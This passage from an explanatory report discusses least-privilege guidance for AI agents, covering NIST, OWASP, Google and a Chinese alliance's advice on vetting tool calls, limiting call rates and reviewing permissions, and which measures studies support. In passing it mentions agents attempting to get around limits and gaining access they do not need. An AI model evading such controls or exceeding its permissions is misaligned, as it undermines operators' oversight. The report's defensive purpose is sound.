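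Other advice focuses on how to apply the rule. NIST suggests different levels of trust depending on how the operator uses the agent. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, recommends checking each tool call before it runs, limiting how often an agent can make calls, and watching for attempts to get around the limits. In its guide for agents like OpenClaw, an alliance of Chinese AI organisations also recommends reviewing the agents' permissions regularly.

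The main difference is that traditional least privilege sets permissions once for each program, while Google argues that an agent's permissions should change with its current task and the user's intentions. Fixed permissions are enough for the mailbox assistant. A general assistant would benefit more from permissions that change, but Noyan's results suggest that software can't yet choose them reliably.

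The studies above support only some of these recommendations. Pirch and colleagues' tests support isolating an agent from its settings and stored keys, and Ji and colleagues' benchmarks support checking tool calls against fixed rules. None of the studies measures the effect of regular permission reviews, limits on the number of calls, or a ban on administrator accounts. Those measures rest on judgement, although the ban on administrator accounts also follows from how Linux treats root. The value of a monthly or yearly permission review is harder to estimate, because it depends on how often an operator's agents gain access they don't need.
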